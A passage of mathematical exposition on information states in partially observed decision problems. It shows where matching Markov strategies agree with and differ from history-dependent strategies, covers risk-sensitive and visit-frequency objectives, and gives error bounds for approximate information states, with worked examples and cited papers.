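By the equivalence lemma, a matching strategy $\rho$ gives the information state and the action the same joint distribution as the original strategy $g$ at every stage. Tang and colleagues state their result for single stages, but the agreement extends one step further, because the next information state follows the same induced kernel under both strategies:

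$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u, K_{t+1} = k') = \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u)\, P^K_t(k' \mid k, u) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k, U_t = u, K_{t+1} = k').$$

So $g$ and $\rho$ agree on any single decision and the information state that follows it. They can differ in how decisions at different stages are correlated, and in details that $K$ leaves out.

In most of the examples below, a fair coin toss produces a bit, 0 or 1. The bit is part of the full state, so the agent sees it, but $K$ is constant and so omits it. The action is also 0 or 1, and the reward equals the action unless stated otherwise. $K$ is an information state here because its next value is certain and the reward depends only on the action.

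### How decisions go together

Suppose there are two decisions, the bit never changes, and $g$ copies it both times. Under $g$, the total reward is 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. The matching strategy $\rho$ chooses each action with probability 1/2, independently at each stage, so its total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both totals have mean 1, but the variance is 1 under $g$ and 1/2 under $\rho$.

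The variance of a total is the sum of the variances at each stage plus twice the covariances between stages. When $K$ and the action determine the reward, the two strategies give the same variance at each stage, so any difference in the total's variance comes from the covariances. Here the covariance between the two rewards is 1/4 under $g$ and 0 under $\rho$. The difference in variance grows with the horizon. Over ten decisions, the total's variance is 25 if the agent keeps copying the bit and 2.5 under the matching strategy.

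The matching strategy's total can also vary more than the original's. If $g$ copies the bit at the first decision and does the opposite at the second, $g$ always earns a total of 1. Each action still has probability 1/2 at each stage, so $\rho$ is the same as before and its total still varies.

The two strategies can also give different probabilities to the same sequence of information states. An example is the workshop agent that tosses a coin before the first signals, with a third decision added. That agent always repairs when it reaches $K_2 = 1$ from $D = 0$, so the sequence $D = 0$, $K_2 = 1$, $K_3 =$ "repaired" has probability 0.08. The matching strategy $\rho$ repairs at $K_2 = 1$ with probability 2/3 whatever $D$ was, so it gives the same sequence a probability of about 0.053. The sequence with $D = 2$ and the same $K_2$ and $K_3$ has probability 0 under the original strategy and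 about 0.027 under $\rho$, so the two sequences together have probability 0.08 under both strategies.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) has a simpler example. An agent takes one action $n$ times and then takes another action that ends the run. A rule that ignores both the past and the stage number can reproduce the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action, where "discounted" means that later stages count for less. But every run of the original agent has length $n + 1$, while run length under the new rule is random. A matching strategy would reproduce this agent exactly because it can use the stage number.

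The wording of such results can suggest more than they prove. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) states that every history-dependent strategy has a Markov counterpart with "the same process distribution", but the formula that follows equates only the joint probabilities of the state and action at each time step.

### Details that the information state omits

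Now suppose action 1 flips the bit and action 0 leaves it unchanged. If $g$ copies the bit, a 1 becomes 0 and a 0 stays 0, so the bit is always 0 at the second stage. The matching strategy takes action 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the bit is, so the bit stays fair. The two strategies therefore give the full state different distributions at the second stage, although the distributions of $K$ and the first reward are the same under both.

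This example also shows why the weights in the matching rule must come from $g$. At the second stage, $g$ copies a bit that is always 0 under $g$, so $\rho$ also takes action 0, and both strategies have an expected total of 1/2. But under $\rho$ the bit is 1 half the time. A strategy that followed $\rho$ at the first stage and then averaged $g$ over the bits generated under $\rho$ would take action 1 with probability 1/2 at the second stage. Its expected total would be 1, twice that of $g$.

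The actual payment at a single stage can have a different distribution too, because the reward condition concerns only its mean. Suppose action 0 pays nothing. Action 1 pays exactly 1 if the bit is 0, and pays 0 or 2 with equal probability if the bit is 1. The expected payment for action 1 is 1 in both cases, so $K$ is still an information state. If $g$ copies the bit, it takes action 1 only when the payment is uncertain:

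| Payment | Probability under $g$ | Probability under $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The mean is 1/2 in both columns, but a payment of 1 occurs only under $\rho$. $K$ and the action have the same joint distribution under both strategies, so the two columns would be identical if $K$ and the action determined the whole distribution of the payment.

Finally, expected rewards can differ once we condition on an earlier information state. As before, suppose the reward equals the action and there is a bit that never changes, but now let $K$ equal the bit at stage 1 and be constant at stage 2. If $g$ copies the bit at both stages, then $\rho$ also copies it at stage 1, but at stage 2 it takes each action with probability 1/2. The expected reward at stage 2 under $g$ is 1 given $K_1 = 1$ and 0 given $K_1 = 0$, while under $\rho$ it is 1/2 in both cases.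 Averaged over $K_1$, it is 1/2 under both strategies.

So an agent that has already seen $K_1$ may not be indifferent between continuing with $g$ and switching to $\rho$. Derman and Strauch's rule avoids this problem for the first stage, because it conditions on the starting state as well as the current one. (Such differences matter more in games, where some equilibrium concepts judge a strategy at every point in play.)

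### The hidden state

In a partially observed problem, the full state is the agent's history, which does not include the machine's true condition. Whether that condition has the same distribution under $g$ and $\rho$ depends on how much $K$ reveals about it.

Let $S_t$ be the hidden state, or any other variable that the agent does not observe. Suppose that, under every strategy, its distribution given the full state depends only on $K$:

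$$\mathbb{P}(S_t = s \mid X_t = x) = \beta_t(s \mid \Psi_t(x)).$$

Given the full state, the action is independent of $S_t$, as shown earlier for histories. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}^g(S_t = s, K_t = k, U_t = u) = \sum_{x:\ \Psi_t(x) = k} \mathbb{P}^g(X_t = x, U_t = u)\, \beta_t(s \mid k) = \beta_t(s \mid k)\, \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u).$$

The same calculation works for $\rho$, and the last factor is the same under both strategies. So at each stage, the two strategies give the same joint distribution of the hidden state, the information state and the action.

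If $K$ is the belief, the condition holds by definition, with $\beta_t(s \mid b) = b(s)$. Summing over beliefs gives

$$\mathbb{P}^g(S_t = s, U_t = u) = \sum_b b(s)\, \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = b, U_t = u) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(S_t = s, U_t = u).$$

*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that for every history-dependent strategy there is a belief strategy, which may vary by stage, that gives the belief and the action the same joint distribution at each stage.

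We can check this on the machine, whose information state carries the same information as the belief. Let $g$ repair with probability 0.9 after (bad, good) and 0.3 after (good, bad), always after two "bad" signals and never after two "good" ones. A machine that is bad at the second decision must have started bad and not been repaired. Under $g$ this has probability $0.02 + 0.08 \cdot 0.1 + 0.08 \cdot 0.7 = 0.084$, where the 0.02 comes from two misleading "good" signals. Under $\rho$, which repairs with probability 0.6 after either mixed order, it is $0.02 + 0.16 \cdot 0.4 = 0.084$. If both strategies then repair only at $K_2 = 1$, they also repair the same share of bad machines at that decision, 5.12% of all machines.

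The machine's condition and the action determine the payment, so at each stage payments of 3, 0 and −1 have the same probabilities under both strategies. The difference in the table above cannot arise here.

The two strategies can give the hidden state different distributions when $K$ is coarser than the belief. In the clock example, $K$ records the size of the clock's error but not its sign. If the clock starts right and $g$ resets it only when it is exactly three minutes fast, then on day four it is four minutes slow with probability 1/16 and never four minutes fast. Under the matching strategy $\rho$, it is four minutes slow with probability 1/32 and four minutes fast with the same probability. Both strategies have the same expected cost, since the cost depends only on the size of the error, but someone who minds only when the clock is slow would prefer $\rho$ on that day.

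The result for beliefs also covers costs that are not averages over hidden states. *ISC-POMDPs* (2025) discusses models in which the cost may be any function of the current belief and the action, including a non-linear one. For example, the cost could penalize uncertainty about the machine. Such a cost is a function of $K$ and $U$, so its expected value is the same under $g$ and $\rho$.

Expected costs may not agree when they depend on the *initial* hidden state, as in the costs that *ISC-POMDPs* introduces, because the current belief may no longer contain enough information about that state. Suppose the workshop repairs the machine if at least one opening signal is "bad", and repairs it again, unnecessarily, at the second decision if both were. The probability that the machine started bad and gets two repairs is then 0.32. After one repair, the belief is the same whatever the opening signals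 were, so the matching strategy repeats the repair with the same probability in every case, $0.34/0.66 = 17/33$. The probability that the machine started bad and gets two repairs becomes $0.48 \cdot \tfrac{17}{33}$, or about 0.25. To make the expected costs agree, $K$ would need to be a joint belief about the initial and current conditions.

### Reproducing whole paths

A strategy can reproduce the path of the information state without knowing the full state, provided it remembers earlier information states and actions. Feinberg's strategy $\sigma$, which takes each action with its conditional probability under $g$ given that record, does this. Under $g$, the next information state follows $P^K$ given everything in the record. By multiplying conditional probabilities in order, we get

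$$\mathbb{P}^g(k_1, u_1, \dots, k_T, u_T) = \nu^K(k_1)\, \sigma_1(u_1 \mid k_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P^K_{t-1}(k_t \mid k_{t-1}, u_{t-1})\, \sigma_t(u_t \mid k_1, u_1, \dots, k_t).$$

The right-hand side is also the probability of this path when the agent follows $\sigma$, so $g$ and $\sigma$ give $K$ and $U$ the same path distribution. If $K$ and the action determine each payment, the total payment also has the same distribution.

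When $g$ copies a fixed bit twice, $\sigma$ chooses its first action at random and then repeats it, so the total is again 0 or 2. The strategy does not use the bit, because its second action depends only on its first. When $K$ contains the bit at stage 1 only, $\sigma$ stores $K_1$ and copies it at stage 2, so the expected later reward given $K_1$ also agrees.

Storing the record takes more memory at every stage. The matching strategy has the same path distribution as $g$ exactly when $\sigma_t$ depends only on $k_t$ for every record that $g$ can produce. This always holds if $K_t$ includes all earlier information states and actions.

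Even $\sigma$ may not reproduce details that $K$ does not contain. At the first decision $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are the same, so if action 1 flips the bit, copying still leaves 0 while $\sigma$ leaves a fair bit.

By contrast, in the theorem of Díaz-Infante Velasco and colleagues, the observations also have the same path distribution under both strategies. Their information state consists of the latest observation and the belief, so an agent can compute the full history from the record of information states, and vice versa. The two strategies are therefore the same rule written in different notation.

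The theorem does not extend this path equality to strategies that use only the current pair. Suppose the hidden state starts as a fair bit, which the agent observes exactly, and then moves permanently to a third value. From then on, the current observation and belief are constant. An agent that remembers the first observation can copy it in its actions at two later stages and earn 0 or 2. A strategy that uses only the current pair has to choose those two actions independently.

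If the information state is the belief alone, the history of beliefs can contain less information than the history of observations. *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* (2014) notes that past beliefs and actions are a function of past observations and actions, so the agent can carry out any strategy based on past beliefs and actions. It describes the partially observed model and the belief model as equivalent "in the sense of cost minimization".

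For example, suppose the workshop always repairs at the first decision and repairs again only if the third signal is "bad". After either signal, the belief assigns probability 1 to the machine being good. A strategy that remembers only beliefs and actions must therefore repeat the repair with probability 0.2 whichever signal arrives. This matches the original strategy's probabilities for paths of beliefs and actions, but not the relation between actions and signals. A "bad" third signal and a second repair occur together with probability 0.2 under the original strategy and 0.04 under its counterpart.

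### When the spread of the total matters

An agent that cares about risk may want to maximise $\mathbb{E}[\phi(\text{total reward})]$, where $\phi$ is an increasing utility function. This is equivalent to maximising the expected total reward when $\phi$ is linear, but when $\phi$ is curved, strategies with the same expected total can have different values.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem through the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that has the same utility as the uncertain total $Z$. They give the approximation

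$$\phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)]\big) \approx \mathbb{E}[Z] + \frac{\phi''(\mathbb{E}[Z])}{2\,\phi'(\mathbb{E}[Z])} \operatorname{Var}[Z].$$

For a concave utility, $\phi''$ is negative, so variance lowers the value of a reward. With $\phi(z) = \sqrt{z}$, copying the bit twice is worth a sure 0.5, while the matching strategy is worth about 0.73. (The spread here is too large for the approximation to be accurate, but it gives the right order.)

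To preserve such values, we can add the reward earned so far to the information state. Let $Z_t$ be the total before stage $t$, and suppose that $K$ and the action determine each payment. Then

$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t + r^K_t(K_t, U_t),$$

so the pair $(K_t, Z_t)$ satisfies the transition condition. It satisfies the reward condition too. A strategy that matches $g$ on this pair gives $(K_T, Z_T, U_T)$ the same joint distribution as $g$ does, and these three quantities determine the final total. In the two-decision example, $Z_2$ equals the first action, so the new matching strategy repeats that action and earns 0 or 2, just as $g$ does.

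This pair can require much less memory than the whole record. After nineteen binary actions, there are 524,288 possible records but only twenty possible totals.

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems whose state the agent sees and whose rewards are a fixed function of state and action. They prove that for any history-dependent strategy, there is a strategy that uses only the current state, accumulated reward and stage number and gives the same distribution of total reward. The two strategies therefore have the same value under any criterion that depends only on that distribution. The paper applies this result to cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people measure gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities, for example by overweighting rare events.

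*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a similar running quantity, called a stock, to the state. It proves that, under conditions on the objective, every history-based strategy has a Markov counterpart on the enlarged state that is no worse, but not necessarily equal, from any starting state and stock.

For some utility functions, the running total is unnecessary if the goal is only to find a best strategy. For $\phi(z) = \tfrac{1}{\gamma} e^{\gamma z}$ with $\gamma \neq 0$, the reward already earned contributes a factor $e^{\gamma Z_t}$, which does not change the ranking of the actions. Lepel and Barakat cite Bäuerle and Rieder's result that straight-line and exponential utilities are the only continuous increasing ones that guarantee an optimal Markov strategy on the original state. Lepel and Barakat also show that this guarantee can fail for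 exponential utilities when the agent distorts probabilities.

Matching on $K$ alone does not preserve exponential utility. With $\gamma = 1$, copying the bit twice has expected utility $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + e^2)$, or about 4.19, while the matching strategy has $\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + e)\big)^2$, or about 3.46. An optimal strategy that does not depend on the past can exist even though matching changes the value of other strategies.

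**Rewards that depend on the hidden state.** In a partially observed problem, the agent may not know how much it has earned. Suppose it bets twice on a fixed, fair hidden bit, earns 1 for each correct bet, and learns nothing until the end. It assigns probability 1/2 to each value throughout, so either bet earns 1/2 on average. The total is 0 or 2 if the agent repeats its first bet, but exactly 1 if it switches.

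A risk-averse agent should therefore switch, and to do so it has to know what its first bet was. It can tell from the joint distribution of the hidden bit and the first payment, because the payment is 1 when the bit matches the bet. The two separate distributions are not enough, because both are fair whichever way the agent bet.

Bäuerle and Rieder accordingly replace the belief with the joint distribution $\mu_t(s, z)$ of the hidden state and the accumulated reward, given the history. (They work with costs, which differ only in sign.) In the notation used here, after action $u$ and signal $y'$ the new distribution is

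$$\mu_{t+1}(s', z') \propto O(y' \mid s') \sum_{\substack{s,\,z:\\ z + R(s,u) = z'}} M(s' \mid s, u)\, \mu_t(s, z).$$

This is the ordinary belief update, except that it also tracks a separate running total for each possible hidden state. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that an agent can act optimally using this distribution and the currently observed part of the state.

Matching on $\mu_t$ also preserves the distribution of the final total, $Z_T + R(S_T, U_T)$. The pair $(S_t, Z_t)$ is a hidden variable whose distribution given the history is $\mu_t$, so by the result on hidden variables, $(S_T, Z_T, U_T)$ has the same distribution under $g$ and its matching strategy.

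Two special cases are simpler. If the rewards do not depend on the hidden state, the agent can compute its running total, and that number together with the ordinary belief is enough. For exponential utility, an optimal agent needs only a reweighted belief:

$$\hat b_t(s) = \frac{\sum_z e^{\gamma z} \mu_t(s, z)}{\sum_{\tilde s,\, z} e^{\gamma z} \mu_t(\tilde s, z)}.$$

In the betting example with $\gamma = -1$, the agent is risk-averse. After it first bets on 1, the reweighted probability that the bit is 1 is about 0.27, because the reweighting puts more weight on the case in which the agent has earned nothing so far. The agent therefore bets on 0 next.

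### Objectives that depend on visit frequencies

Other objectives concern how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Let $d(k, u)$ be the fraction of stages in a run at which the information state is $k$ and the action is $u$:

$$d(k, u) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{K_t = k,\ U_t = u\}.$$

The expected frequencies $\mathbb{E}[d]$ are averages of the stage probabilities, so they are the same under $g$ and $\rho$. It follows that $f(\mathbb{E}[d])$ is also the same for any function $f$. But $\mathbb{E}[f(d)]$, the expected value of $f$ applied to the frequencies in a single run, can differ.

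For example, a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B. The robot then returns to the corridor and chooses a room to visit last. The goal is to see both rooms. A robot that remembers its first visit always succeeds by choosing the other room. The matching strategy, which uses only the current location, chooses each room with probability 1/2 and succeeds half the time. Both strategies visit each room once on average. No other strategy that uses only the current location and stage number does better than the matching strategy, because the first room is random and the corridor looks the same after either visit.

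Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, study this distinction for discounted frequencies in systems whose state the agent sees. Their objectives include visiting all states evenly, imitating another agent's frequencies, and keeping the worst of several costs low. Each can be written as minimising a convex $f$, for which $\mathbb{E}[f(d)]$ is at least $f(\mathbb{E}[d])$. Santos and colleagues prove that history-dependent strategies can do strictly better than all Markov strategies when the objective is evaluated on a single run.

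For finite horizons, adding running visit counts to the information state makes the matching rule work, as adding a running total does. The agent can update the counts from $K_t$ and $U_t$, so $K_t$ together with the counts is also an information state. The final value of $f$ is a function of the last of these larger states and the last action, so a strategy that matches $g$ on them has the same $\mathbb{E}[f(d)]$ as $g$.

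Santos and colleagues likewise add a running record of discounted frequencies to the state, and prove that the agent can then act optimally for any finite cut-off of the horizon. In their setting this usually saves no memory. A visit at a later stage adds a smaller amount, so the frequencies generally reveal when each visit took place, and hence the whole history. (They state that this is always so, but there are exceptions. If the discount factor satisfies $\gamma + \gamma^2 = 1$, one visit at the first stage adds as much as two visits at the second and third.)

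Finding the best strategy is also hard in general. Santos and colleagues show that deciding whether any strategy can reach a given value of $\mathbb{E}[f(d)]$ is NP-hard, even when $f$ is smooth and convex. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target. The agent includes or skips one number at each stage, and $f$ is the squared distance between the sum of the included numbers and the target.

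Searching ahead from the current state and the running frequencies can still help in practice. In eight of nine test settings, this search method had a better average single-run result than the strategy that minimises $f(\mathbb{E}[d])$, and in the ninth the two results were about the same.

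## What if the summary is not, or only nearly, an information state?

The equivalence lemma requires both conditions to hold exactly, and many summaries do not meet them. For example, Subramanian and colleagues note that an information state identified from data will not be exact. When the conditions do not hold exactly, a matching strategy can earn more or less than the original, and the difference may be large or negligible.

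### The copied bit

An agent sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then chooses an action, also 0 or 1. The summary $K_1$ is constant, so it omits the bit. $K_2$ is 1 if the action equals the bit and 0 otherwise. The agent earns nothing at stage 1 and earns $K_2$ at stage 2.

The reward condition holds, but the transition condition fails. After action 1, $K_2$ always equals the bit, although $K_1$ is the same for both values of the bit.

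If $g$ copies the bit, then $K_2$ is always 1 and $g$ earns 1. The matching strategy $\rho$ chooses each action with probability 1/2 regardless of the bit, so $K_2$ is 1 half the time and $\rho$ earns 1/2. The proof of the lemma fails where it replaces the probability of the next summary, given the current summary and action, with an entry of a common kernel. Here the probability that $K_2 = 1$ is 1 under $g$ and 1/2 under $\rho$, whichever action the agent took.

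A different averaging rule would not help, because every strategy that uses only $K$ earns 1/2. A strategy that always does the opposite of the bit earns 0, yet takes each action exactly as often as the copying strategy.

### When the match holds anyway

The two conditions are sufficient for the lemma's conclusions but not necessary. Suppose the agent's actions never affect the full state, and the reward depends only on $K$ and the action. Then $X_t$ has the same distribution under every strategy, and so does $K_t$. Therefore

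$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u) = \mathbb{P}(K_t = k)\, \rho_t(u \mid k) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k, U_t = u),$$

and $g$ and $\rho$ have the same expected reward at every stage, even if $K$ is not Markov.

For example, a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It rains on Monday and on Tuesday independently, each with probability 1/2, and Wednesday's weather is always the same as Monday's. Let $K$ be the current day's weather. On Tuesday, $K$ omits Monday's weather, which determines Wednesday's, so the transition condition fails.

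Suppose the commuter carries an umbrella on Tuesday only if it rained on Monday. Under the matching strategy, the commuter carries one on Tuesday with probability 1/2. Under both strategies, the commuter gets wet on Tuesday with probability 1/4, and the umbrella has no effect on Wednesday's weather.

However, less carries over than with an information state. For example, an umbrella on Tuesday is always followed by rain on Wednesday under the original strategy, but only half the time under the matching strategy.

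### A bound for near misses

Now suppose the two conditions hold approximately. Let $r^K$ and $P^K$ be any reward function and kernel on the summary such that, for every stage, full state $x$ and action $u$,

$$\big| r_t(x, u) - r^K_t(\Psi_t(x), u) \big| \le \varepsilon,$$

$$d_{TV}\big( \mathbb{P}(K_{t+1} = \cdot \mid X_t = x, U_t = u),\; P^K_t(\,\cdot \mid \Psi_t(x), u) \big) \le \delta.$$

The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Let $R$ be the largest value of $r^K$ minus its smallest.

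Let $d_t$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of $K_t$ under $g$ and under $\rho$. No action comes before $K_1$, so $d_1 = 0$.

Under $g$, the distribution of $K_{t+1}$ given $K_t = k$ and $U_t = u$ is an average over full states with summary $k$. Each distribution in the average is within $\delta$ of $P^K_t(\,\cdot \mid k, u)$, so the average is too. Replacing the average with $P^K_t$ therefore changes the distribution of $K_{t+1}$ by at most $\delta$. The same holds under $\rho$.

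After both replacements, the two calculations use the same action probabilities $\rho_t(u \mid k)$ and the same kernel, and they differ only in the distribution of $K_t$. Passing two distributions through the same random step cannot move them further apart, so

$$d_{t+1} \le d_t + 2\delta, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad d_t \le 2\delta(t-1).$$

The joint distributions of $K_t$ and $U_t$ are also at most $d_t$ apart, which changes the expected value of $r^K_t$ by at most $R\,d_t$. Replacing $r$ with $r^K$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ under each strategy. The expected rewards at stage $t$ therefore differ by at most $2\varepsilon + 2R\delta(t-1)$. Summing over the stages gives

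$$|J(g) - J(\rho)| \le 2T\varepsilon + R\,\delta\,T(T-1).$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, the two totals are equal, as in the lemma. With $T = 10$, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$, about a tenth of the possible range of a ten-stage total. With $T = 100$ and the same other values, the bound is 101, which is too large to be useful.

Growth with $T^2$ can actually occur, as the following example shows. Suppose a machine starts out working and gives a reward of 1 each day it works. Each day the operator sees a fresh fair bit and presses button 0 or button 1. If the button differs from the bit, the machine breaks permanently before the next day with probability 0.02. Otherwise it keeps working. Let $K$ record only whether the machine works, and let a working machine break with probability 0.01 under $P^K$, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

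An operator who copies the bit earns 10 over ten days. Under the matching strategy, a working machine breaks with probability 0.01 each day, and the expected total is about 9.56. The gap is 0.44, while the bound is 0.9. With a hundred equally likely symbols and a hundred buttons, an operator following the matching strategy would almost always press a wrong button, and the gap would be about 0.85.

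In other problems the bound is much too pessimistic. Go back to the workshop, and suppose the second opening signal is correct with probability 0.81 instead of 0.8. The machine is now bad with probability 0.484 after (bad, good) and 0.516 after (good, bad), so the difference $D$ is no longer quite an information state. With the best choices of $r^K$ and $P^K$, the errors are:

- 0.064 in the expected reward for a repair at the first decision;
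- 0.0096 in the probabilities of the next summary;
- 0.041 in the expected reward for a repair at the second decision.

At the second decision, $r^K$ ranges from −1 to 2.94. With a separate error for each stage, the argument above gives a bound of $2(0.064 + 0.041) + 2 \cdot 3.94 \cdot 0.0096$, or about 0.28.

The workshop's routine repairs after (good, bad) but not after (bad, good). Suppose it also repairs after two "bad" signals, never repairs after two "good" ones, and repairs at the second decision only when $K_2 = 1$. The routine then earns only 0.0035 more than its matching strategy.

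The bound is loose partly because it uses the largest error at every stage, although most runs involve no error. The same proof works with each error averaged over the full states and actions that occur under $g$ and under $\rho$. This reduces the bound to about 0.04.

### Approximate information states

Subramanian and colleagues have a theory of summaries that are nearly information states, but it concerns the best achievable reward rather than the reward of a given strategy. They call a summary, together with $r^K$ and $P^K$, an approximate information state if, for every history and action, the reward error is at most $\varepsilon_t$ and the distance between the true and approximate distributions of the next summary is at most $\delta_t$.

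They allow a choice of distance. Each choice starts from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions and measures how far apart two distributions can put the expected value of one of them:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big| \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\nu[f] \big|.$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, this is twice the total variation distance used above. If it contains all functions whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, this is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a summary is a position on a line, the next position is certain to be 3.01, and the approximate model predicts 3.00 with certainty. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

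An error in a distribution matters because it can change expected future reward. For a function $V$, let $c_{\mathcal{F}}(V)$ be the smallest positive number $c$ for which $V/c$ is in $\mathcal{F}$. Then the expected values of $V$ under $\mu$ and $\nu$ differ by at most $c_{\mathcal{F}}(V)\, d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu, \nu)$. For the version of total variation used here, $c_{\mathcal{F}}(V)$ is half the range of $V$. For the Wasserstein distance, it is the steepest slope of $V$, so small position errors are harmless only if nearby positions have similar expected future reward.

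Let $\hat V_t(k)$ be the optimal value computed backwards from $r^K$ and $P^K$, as if $K$ were an information state. Starting from $\alpha_{T+1} = 0$, define

$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon_t + c_{\mathcal{F}}(\hat V_{t+1})\, \delta_t + \alpha_{t+1}.$$

By the theorem, $\hat V_t(\Psi_t(h))$ is within $\alpha_t$ of the true optimal value after every history $h$. A strategy optimal in the approximate model has a value at most $2\alpha_t$ below the optimum in the real problem. The factor is 2 because the true optimum may be as much as $\alpha_t$ above $\hat V_t$ and the strategy's true value as much as $\alpha_t$ below it.

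With the errors and range used above, the optimal value from stage $t+1$ onwards has a range of at most $(T-t)R$. This gives $\alpha_1 = T\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}R\delta T(T-1)$, so $2\alpha_1$ is the same 1.1 as in the matching bound. The two bounds agree because, in the real problem, $\rho$ and $g$ both earn nearly what $\rho$ earns in the approximate model, with the same error. For $\rho$, this holds because Subramanian and colleagues also prove that any strategy on the summary earns nearly the same in the real problem as in the approximate model. Their result doesn't cover $g$, which uses details that the summary omits, but the averaging step above does.

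Subramanian and colleagues note that the recursion can also be tightened by replacing the term $c_{\mathcal{F}}(\hat V_{t+1})\,\delta_t$ with the largest actual error in the expected value of $\hat V_{t+1}$. Mistaking one summary for another then adds no error to the recursion if the two have the same value.

An algorithm can also use these definitions to learn a summary. It can estimate the errors from data and adjust $\Psi$, $r^K$ and $P^K$ together to reduce a weighted sum $\lambda\varepsilon^2 + (1-\lambda)\delta^2$.

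### Keeping a window of recent signals

Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, study an agent that keeps only its last $\ell$ actions and signals. They build $r^K$ and $P^K$ by computing the belief as if the run had begun just before those $\ell$ steps.

Their main assumption is that each belief update shrinks the total variation distance between any two beliefs by at least a fixed factor $\kappa < 1$. Two histories with the same last $\ell$ actions and signals then lead to beliefs at most $\kappa^\ell$ apart. For discounted problems with rewards between 0 and $\bar r$ and discount factor $\gamma$, they show that the optimal values of the real and approximate models differ by at most

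$$\frac{2\bar r \kappa^\ell}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\bar r \gamma \kappa^\ell}{(1-\gamma)(1 - \gamma + \gamma\kappa^\ell)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\bar r = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the largest possible total is 10. The bound is about 0.19 for a window of length 10 and about 0.0002 for one of length 20. But with two actions and two signals, there are about a million windows of length 10 and a trillion of length 20.

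The assumption is strong, and the workshop's machine, which never wears out, does not satisfy it. If the agent leaves the machine alone, a "bad" signal changes beliefs of 1/17 and 1/5 to 1/5 and 1/2, which are further apart.

Anjarlekar and colleagues also tighten the general bound for approximate information states. The usual proof adds the error from mispredicting the next summary to the error in its value, as if both could be at their largest at once. Their inequality allows for the fact that they cannot. With the usual total variation distance and rewards between 0 and $\bar r$, their argument bounds the error in the optimal value by

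$$\frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\delta\bar r/(1-\gamma)}{1 - \gamma + \gamma\delta/2},$$

whereas the older bound has $1 - \gamma$ alone in the denominator. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar r = 1$, this only lowers the bound from 1 to 0.96. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it lowers it from 100, which is the largest possible total, to about 67. So the improvement is substantial only when $\delta$ is not small compared with $1 - \gamma$, and in that range even the better bound is weak.

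### Acting on a single estimate

An agent can also reduce its history to one guess at the hidden state and act as if the guess were correct, which is called certainty-equivalent control. In the linear-Gaussian problem with quadratic costs, this is optimal if the guess is the conditional mean.

A summary of the history is generally not an information state. For example, if the workshop's machine is bad with probability 0.4, a repair earns 0.6 on average, but an agent that acts only on the machine's most likely condition treats the machine as good and does not repair it.

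Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, bound the loss by treating the guess as an approximate information state. Let $\eta_t$ be the expected distance between the hidden state and the guess, after whichever history makes it largest. Suppose that for hidden states a distance $d$ apart, the costs of an action differ by at most $L^c d$ and the distributions of the next hidden state by at most $L^P d$ in Wasserstein distance. Then the guess satisfies the definition with

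$$\varepsilon_t = L^c \eta_t, \qquad \delta_t = L^P \eta_t + \eta_{t+1}.$$

The error $\delta_t$ has two parts. The present guess may be wrong, which affects the prediction of the next hidden state, and the next guess may also differ from that state. The loss is at most $2\alpha_t$, as before.

If a sensor's readings are never wrong by more than a distance $b$, an agent that trusts the latest reading loses at most a constant times $b$. The constant depends on the horizon and on how smooth the costs and dynamics are. Large errors are tolerable if they are rare after every history. For example, a sensor that is within 0.1 of the truth 98% of the time, and within 5 otherwise, has an expected error of at most $0.98 \cdot 0.1 + 0.02 \cdot 5 = 0.198$.

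Bozkurt and colleagues also describe a case in which the approach is unsuitable. The agent can learn the hidden state by accepting a penalty, but a certainty-equivalent agent never does, because it acts as if it already knew the state. When the penalty is small, an agent that sometimes accepts it may do better.

### Acting on a summary that fails

Sometimes an agent must use a summary that is far from being an information state. Sinha and Mahajan use the term "agent state" for any summary that the agent can update from its latest action and signal, $K_{t+1} = \varphi(K_t, U_t, Y_{t+1})$.

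Some agent states are information states. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart when the agent observes only velocities. If the agent knows the starting positions and the readings are exact, it can add up the velocities to recover the current positions. Other agent states, such as the last signal alone, may not even have their own kernel.

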